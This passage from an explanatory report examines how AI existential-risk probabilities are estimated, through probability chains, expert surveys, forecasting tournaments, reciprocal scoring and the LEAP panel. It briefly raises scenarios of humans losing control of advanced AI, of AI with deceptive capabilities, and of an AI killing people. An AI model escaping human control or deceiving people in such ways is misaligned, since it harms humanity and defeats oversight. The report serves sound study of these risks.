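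Drawing each answer independently is also the method's weak point, and Bates calls it "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated. A person who thinks AI will be hard to make safe probably also thinks it will be hard to contain. The simulation can combine one respondent's pessimism about safety with another's optimism about containment, producing a set of beliefs that nobody holds. If the answers rise and fall together, both very low and very high totals become more common, and the ordinary average rises above 18.7%.

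### A chain for the good outcome

People rarely apply the same method to a dramatically good future, though they could. Such a future by 2050 probably needs AI or something equally powerful to arrive, people to keep control of it, politics to stay stable enough to avoid a major war or a dictatorship, and most people to share in the gains.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. She might then give 85% for control, 70% for stable politics and 60% for fair distribution, each assuming the ones before. The last three multiply to 35.7%, close to the 35% chance she gave a dramatically good world if AI arrived. Multiplying all four gives a 21.4% chance that AI arrives and leads to such a world. If losing control always meant catastrophe, it would add 60% × 15% = 9 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic future. Failures of politics or distribution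 would mostly lead to a middling world, so they reduce the chance of a very good future without adding much to the chance of a terrible one.

The multiple-stage fallacy can make a dramatically good future look impossible, just as it can with catastrophe. If she added four more requirements to this chain, such as no severe pandemic and no collapse in people's sense of purpose, and gave each a 90% chance, her estimate would fall from 21.4% to 14%.

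The steps are also linked, so success at one can make another more or less likely. Governments that manage to cooperate on controlling AI are probably more likely to share its benefits. But if a few people have perfect control of very powerful machines, they may no longer need anyone else's consent, so success at the second step could make the last two harder.

In *How Likely Is a Far-Future Utopia?*, Tomasik (2014), who writes about how to reduce suffering, considered a much more demanding outcome, asking whether humanity could reach a good future that lasts. A machine-written abstract of the essay lists several obstacles. Competition between countries, companies or AI systems rewards seeking power more than acting ethically, and values may drift over very long periods. Even well-meaning people might create conscious software that suffers on an enormous scale. The abstract concludes that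 utopia may be less likely than continued struggle, vast suffering or extinction unless people make a deliberate effort, though better coordination and moral progress would help.

"Everything must go right" seems the better description of Tomasik's utopia, because one serious failure at any time could end it. Drifting values are much less of a threat to a good world in 2050, which only has to last until then. Several of its conditions can also be met in more than one way. Most people might share in the gains through taxes, through public ownership or simply because AI made most goods very cheap. If each of those had an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 66%, which is higher than the 60% in the chain. A good 2050 needs all of a few broad conditions, but there are several routes to each, so people who count only the conditions will tend to guess too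 low and people who count only the routes will tend to guess too high.

Lifland wanted forecasters of AI risk to begin from this end. He compared it to a board game, where players look for positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. One such position might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down while safer AI systems help with research on control. Carlsmith replied that this was too broad for his purposes, since it would bring in misuse, disasters unrelated to AI and merely mediocre futures. An estimate that divides 100% among good, catastrophic and middling futures has to include all of these, though a report about power-seeking AI can reasonably leave them out.

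### Writing the scenarios first

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees, diagrams that start from a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and work back to the failures that could cause it. An "and" gate requires all the failures leading into it to occur, while an "or" gate requires only one. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the history of this method and explain why it transfers badly to AI. A reactor has known parts that fail in ways engineers can list beforehand, whereas a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and its errors can be hard to see.

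The obvious remedy is to put more effort into making the list. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. They base this on an exercise that American insurers already do for terrorism. In one case, the insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, given the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

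Carpenter and his co-authors divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second, so that someone can estimate their probability. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, provided that scenarios aren't too expensive to produce and assess. They want the team that writes the scenarios to be independent of the team that assesses them, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a story are poor judges of how likely it is. They also expect the exercise to calm some fears, since spelling out every step of a scenario may show that it depends on several unlikely ones.

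This deals with missing routes better than Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two. But the underwriters still have to estimate the probability of each scenario, which is the hardest part, because there are no past claims from AI catastrophes. A long list can also make the total too high, the opposite of the error Yudkowsky warns about. If the underwriters give each of fifty independent scenarios a 1% chance because 1% feels like the smallest sensible number, the chance of at least one is 39%.

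Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describe a similar problem. They write that the study of catastrophic AI risk has become better at developing scenarios but has "limited methods for assigning probabilities to these scenarios", or for comparing how much they matter. They compare a proposal to estimate each scenario's risk separately with one to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. A network can represent the links that Bates's simulation ignored, and forecasters can update it as test results and incidents come in.

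It also needs many more numbers. Carlsmith's chain needs six, because it stops at the first premise that fails. A forecaster needs 63 to describe every combination of six yes-or-no events without assuming that any are unrelated. Most of those numbers would have to come from experts' judgment, and Jackson and colleagues name the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one of the method's main limits.

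## Surveying AI researchers

Because most of these estimates rely on judgment, several teams have surveyed large groups of experts. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to people from two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field, and 170 people replied, just under a third. The typical respondent gave an even chance that by 2040 to 2050 machines would be able to do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" result, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 18%. But the average was 24% among people from a conference on AGI and 8% among the most cited authors, so the overall figure depended heavily on how many people from each group replied.

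AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, tries to avoid this problem by writing to everyone who meets a fixed standard. It has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey. In 2023 they looked for everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, about 92% of the names. About 1,600 addresses didn't work, and 2,778 of the remaining people, or 15%, took part.

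The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or a donation of the same value, to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied far more often, so the team made the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about danger wouldn't affect whether they took part.

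Each person answers a random selection of the questions, and for some topics the software also picks one of several wordings at random. Large groups formed this way should hold similar views, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must have caused the difference.

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

All respondents answer a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, respondents say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run". They divide 100% among five answers: "extremely good" (such as people's lives improving very quickly), "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

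The median probability researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three years.

The medians of separate categories needn't add up to 100%, so the 10% and 5% figures don't imply that researchers expect a middling future with 85% probability. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which offered the same five answers, the medians from best to worst were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75%. The categories are also vague, so researchers who expect the same future may disagree about whether to call it "on balance good" or "extremely good".

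In a 2023 survey, 64% of AI researchers gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

A survey that lets people pick only one answer can't show how likely they think each outcome is. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers what effect they expected AI to have in the long term. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected a very good or fairly good effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. The 9.7% is the share of researchers who chose that answer, not the chance they give to disaster. Someone who thinks disaster has a 20%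 chance and success an 80% chance would tick "very good", and the results wouldn't include the 20%.

### The question about extinction

Each respondent also gets one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first is about future AI advances causing this outcome, and the second is about people's inability to control advanced AI causing it. The third, added in 2023, is the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years.

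AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the answers to the general extinction question, but not the split among the five outcomes. The table shows how the main results have changed. Its dates are the years by which researchers as a group gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

| Round | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Extinction or disempowerment (median) |
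|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | not asked |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The typical estimate of the risk seems to have doubled in just over a year, but opinion moved much less than that. Taking the three wordings together, about 47% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. People like round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%. Once slightly more than half of them answered 10% or more, the median jumped from 5% to 10%. The mean, or ordinary average, rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. (The 2023 mean comes from Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.)

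The median also doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that in the 2024 round a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He thinks an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but says that here "the field can't agree on anything".

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts much of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When answers vary so widely, most researchers must be some way from the truth, and she advises treating the results as rough guesses. She still finds them useful because people used to claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. The surveys show that this claim is false, even if every number in them is wrong. They are much weaker evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

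It is also unclear what outcome the respondents had in mind. Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses, because some respondents' comments described disasters other than extinction. Headlines that report a "10% chance of extinction" leave out disempowerment, which may account for much of the 10%.

### Answers that don't fit together

In the 2023 answers, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but the mean for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%. These figures contradict each other because the survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the first should be at least as high as the second. The first question also assumes that HLMI arrives, which should raise its figure further. A few researchers may think disempowerment would be tolerable, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

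The format of the questions probably explains more. Someone who divides 100% among five outcomes sees the alternatives to disaster listed and has to take every point for disaster away from them, while someone who fills in a single box for the chance of extinction does neither. Both medians were 5%, so the gap comes from the people who gave high answers.

Naming a cause also seems to have raised the estimates. In 2023, the median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the general question. The first should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could lead to extinction. Perhaps a specific cause makes the disaster easier to picture.

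Asking about occupations rather than tasks makes a much bigger difference. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every occupation was 69 years later than the year they gave for every task. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

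Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others, including one that asked respondents to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking of such a job may well have led people to put full automation further off. As a rough check, the team asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered during their careers. Extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations.

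The survey team also asks about dates in two ways. Half the respondents see fixed probabilities and supply the years, so they might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The other half see fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and supply the probabilities. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. It records "never" as 100 million years.

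In 2023, respondents who supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040. Those who supplied probabilities gave it the same chance within 34 years, by about 2057. The question format alone produced this 17-year gap, which is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out.

But each round uses both formats, so the format can't easily explain a change from one round to the next. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts for HLMI than of any particular arrival date.

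### From "the long run" to 2050

None of these questions is about what the world will be like in 2050. "In the long run" could mean centuries, and the general question about extinction has no time limit.

In 2023 researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, or say 52% by 2050. Multiplying this by the mean of 9% for an extremely bad outcome gives a rough estimate of about 4.7% for the chance that HLMI arrives by 2050 and sooner or later turns out extremely badly. The same step would roughly halve the chance of an extremely good outcome. This calculation assumes that people who expect HLMI early are no more worried than the rest, which may be wrong.

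Only part of the 4.7% would fall before 2050. The median researcher gave a 20% chance that technology would be advancing dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be thirty years after. So even if HLMI arrives in the early 2040s, the typical respondent expects many of its effects, good and bad, to come after mid-century. If the answers about occupations are the better guide, the chance of HLMI by 2050 is also far below 50%.

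In 2023, the median answer to the extinction question with a 100-year limit was 5%. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 1.4% by 2050, but as with Ord's estimate, the risk by then could be anything from close to zero to the full 5%.

### Lightning and "1 in X"

In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues, who also ran a forecasting tournament, reported a much larger wording effect. They asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI in two ways. One group gave a probability. The other first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

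If AI researchers reacted in the same way, their 5% and 10% would mean very little. Perhaps people who are not used to small probabilities write 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely". Grace gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%.
- Many researchers answered 10% or 50%. If 5% is really a tiny number in disguise, it is unclear what those answers mean.
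- People who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI have probably come across other small probabilities, but they give similar or slightly higher estimates than everyone else.
- As far as she knows, only one experiment has found the effect, and its lower answers may not be the better ones.

Her first two points are good replies to the idea that people round tiny numbers up, but they are weaker against the possibility that many respondents have no settled estimate and look for a clue in the question. An empty box for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 100, while an example about lightning suggests odds of one in hundreds of thousands, and neither clue contains any information about AI. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so we can't tell which mattered.

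AI researchers work with numbers every day and know more about the subject than the graduates did, so they may be harder to sway. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample, as it already does with other wordings. Until someone does, the experiment is a strong reason to distrust the public's estimates but a weaker one to distrust the researchers'.

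### Who answers, and who doesn't

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. In the 2024 round, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580. Researchers who worry about AI might be more willing to fill in a survey about its future.

Grace replies that such rates are normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% is expected for lists of more than 20,000 names. This is true, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

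The survey invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Campaigners therefore can't have produced that median by responding in large numbers.

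Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so the estimates from a perfectly balanced sample might be slightly higher. These findings reflect only the views of people who answered. To learn about those who didn't, Grace suggests offering some of them much more than $50 and comparing their views with everyone else's.

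Who is invited may matter more than who replies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. People seldom spend a career on something they expect to fail or end in disaster. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite. People at these companies see the newest systems first, but they also have the most to gain from them.

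Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This doesn't mean the others think it improbable, since a researcher could consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

### Safety leaders, a Harvard audience and a panel of chatbots

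In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit on existential risk surveyed leading figures in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, although most of the group expected AGI by 2035.

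The safety leaders' median estimate is two and a half times that of the AI researchers. A survey of safety leaders is a poor way to find out whether careful thought leads people to a high estimate. They have probably thought about the question for longer than almost anyone else, but people usually choose this work because they already think the danger is great, and the organisers chose whom to invite. The respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction alone below 10%, and another didn't count a future without humans as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

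Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was there to present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median probability given to the outcome that AI Impacts asks about rose from about 50% to about 70%.

People who attend a talk on a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and the survey differed from the original in two ways that would raise the answers. It told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and it replaced the empty box with seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The researchers' usual answer of 5% is at the bottom of that list, and the middle option is 40–60%. A person with no firm view may take the middle option as the normal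 one, and the audience's median before the talk was in that range.

The rise from 50% to 70% also looks bigger than it was. Because people answered in ranges, the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, while the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer. Those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them. The sample is very small, and some people may have wanted to please the speaker, but the results suggest that a newcomer's estimate depends partly on whose arguments they heard last.

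*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The typical answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in the 2024 round. This is hardly independent support for the researchers' estimate, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal of news about what AI researchers said in surveys.

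### A panel with a lower threshold

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could revise their own. Unlike a single questionnaire, this can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a definition.

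The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic result by late 2030 if companies and governments take no extra precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical precautions, five risks still had a chance above 10%.

These estimates are for much smaller events than extinction, though they sound far more alarming than a 10% chance of extinction with no deadline. The panel counted a result as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold, with damage equal to about a sixth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Most futures with a catastrophe of that size would still count as middling in 2050.

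Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds aren't equivalent. Their scale puts a million deaths in the same category as the worldwide collapse of democracy, and they suggest that a permanent dictatorship might belong closer to 100 million deaths. An expert who gave a 15% chance may have been thinking of any of these outcomes.

A reader also can't combine the 24 figures into one, because the categories overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the same attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and competition between developers could have made it more likely. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent, and these are not.

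## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

People can answer a survey question within seconds and never think about it again. Forecasting tournaments require more effort, because participants write down their reasons, argue with teammates, revise their numbers and compete for prizes. If survey answers vary so widely because people answer in haste, tournament forecasts should vary less.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed rewarding people for useful explanations as well as accurate forecasts. They would grade an explanation by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, reads a rival team's argument and moves to 50%. If the event happens, her score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, and the rival team gains 0.24. If it doesn't happen, her score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25, and the rival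 team loses 0.16.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of an American intelligence agency's contest to forecast world events, where questions usually resolved within about a year. The other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers. The Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that both groups had "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

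Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for persuading others, forecasting smaller events that could lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or guessing what other participants would say, rather than for predicting extinction.

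The table gives the median forecasts for AI, from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of people die within five years. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
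| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is about 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100, but about 37 times by 2050, because the two groups also disagreed about timing. The experts placed more than a third of their risk for the century before 2050, roughly what an even spread over the years would give. The superforecasters placed only about a twelfth of theirs before 2050, so spreading their 0.38% for 2100 evenly over the years would give a 2050 figure more than four times their actual estimate.

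Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 3.85%, and thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause one (1.83%) than AI. Their smallest figures are probably less precise than they look. For extinction by 2100, their medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. A gap this large suggests that many of them had only a rough idea of how small the risk was, although medians for separate causes needn't add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have been allowing for unlisted dangers.

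The Institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters. Both gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought the risk from it was low.

### Four months of argument

In the teams' summaries, people who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others listed many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

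They also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if people had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but is less so if people look for support for what they already believe when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried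 everyone else was.

A more charitable explanation is that the debate contained little new evidence. Many of the experts had been hearing these arguments for years. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading danger. A different set of experts would probably have given a lower median.

Neither group has a clearly better record so far. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two did about equally well overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For another project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI and tried to work out why.

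### Reciprocal scoring

A tournament can't reward people for correctly forecasting human extinction, and few people want to wait until 2100 for a prize. For questions about years after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other people's forecasts.

In the version that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe, the organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. The organisers can grade a prediction about 2100 within days because they need only the other team's median.

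This can reward accuracy if a team knows that the other is equally skilled, has the same evidence and is trying just as hard to be right. Its best guess at the other team's answer is then its own best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if all the teams expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and graded others against the outcomes with a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on questions they can answer, but it can't show that anyone can forecast the year 2100.

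The method also fails if people agree for bad reasons. It is related to the economist John Maynard Keynes's thought experiment about a newspaper beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose, regardless of their own taste. If both teams share a misconception, both will score well. They could also score well by colluding or by settling on a lazy answer such as a round number, so the organisers have to prevent collusion and lazy answers.

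A forecaster who knows more than the others gets no reward for it. Suppose a virologist has seen an unpublished result that makes her put the risk of some pandemic at 10%. If she expects the other team, which hasn't seen the result, to say 2%, she will score best by predicting 2%.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the medians of the experts and the superforecasters. The virologist could therefore have reported her 10% without losing anything. But her reciprocal score didn't depend on the accuracy of her own forecast, so it gave her only an indirect incentive to think hard about it.

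People who scored well on this test tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of experts, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, below the median for superforecasters as a whole. For 2050 it was 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the lower figures.

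It is a weak reason, though. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose view is far from the median will often guess the median badly, even if she is right about AI.

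### A panel that answers every month

The tournament was a single event, so it couldn't show how opinions changed as AI improved. In June 2025 the Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

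Many of the questions will have a clear answer within a few years. For instance, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The Institute can check who was right and ask the same people again to see whether they have changed their minds.

On questions that let experts express their uncertainty, about half of the total spread came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the range each expert considered possible. Even if they all agreed on a single forecast, it would probably still cover a wide range of futures.

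### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's first survey, whose results Murphy and colleagues published on 10 November 2025, described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

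The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. The two figures can differ, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

Two forecasters who disagree about the chance of rapid progress can predict the same share of panelists choosing "rapid". Suppose one forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, so on average she expects a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another forecaster gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, but expects every panelist to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. He also expects an average share of 24% (0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 20%).

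A reader, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), found the problem and described it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard had first objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that people who expected less had no option to choose. One of the report's authors defended the question, replying that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true, but he agreed to say that the figures were about the "best matching" scenario.

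On 20 November Bouchard added a more serious objection, that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Another reader, who writes as titotal, raised this with the Institute. By 2 December its staff had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The correction fixed the description but didn't reveal what the experts believed. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too, so some of the answers may be probabilities after all. The Institute's approach was sensible because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid". In 2030 it can instead count how many panelists say it was, and grade the forecasts against that count.

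### The panel's forecasts for AGI and for 2040

In spring 2026 the Institute avoided this mistake by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The staff can still settle the question by counting votes.

The definition requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

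A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

The same survey asked how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale that Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

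Levels 9 and 10 on Silver's scale correspond roughly to transformative technology, so experts gave AI about a 35% chance of being transformative by 2040, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some may think AI could change the world as much as farming did while still falling short of the best professionals in a few occupations. The scale measures only the size of the change, not whether it is good.

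Among people who answered both in summer 2025 and in the later survey, the experts' average estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### An AI catastrophe, under slow and rapid progress

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The conditional forecasts below are from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The overall medians are from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which relayed a Bloomberg article.

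| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament used nearly the same definition in 2022, and the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 have risen only slightly since then. Their figure for 2030 is now ten times as high, though it covers about half as many years. The experts' figure for 2050 has fallen from 5% to 2%. The 5% came from 30 people in the tournament, which was about existential risk, while LEAP draws on a much broader range of experts, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The gap between experts and superforecasters is now much smaller, and the choice of experts is probably one of the main reasons.

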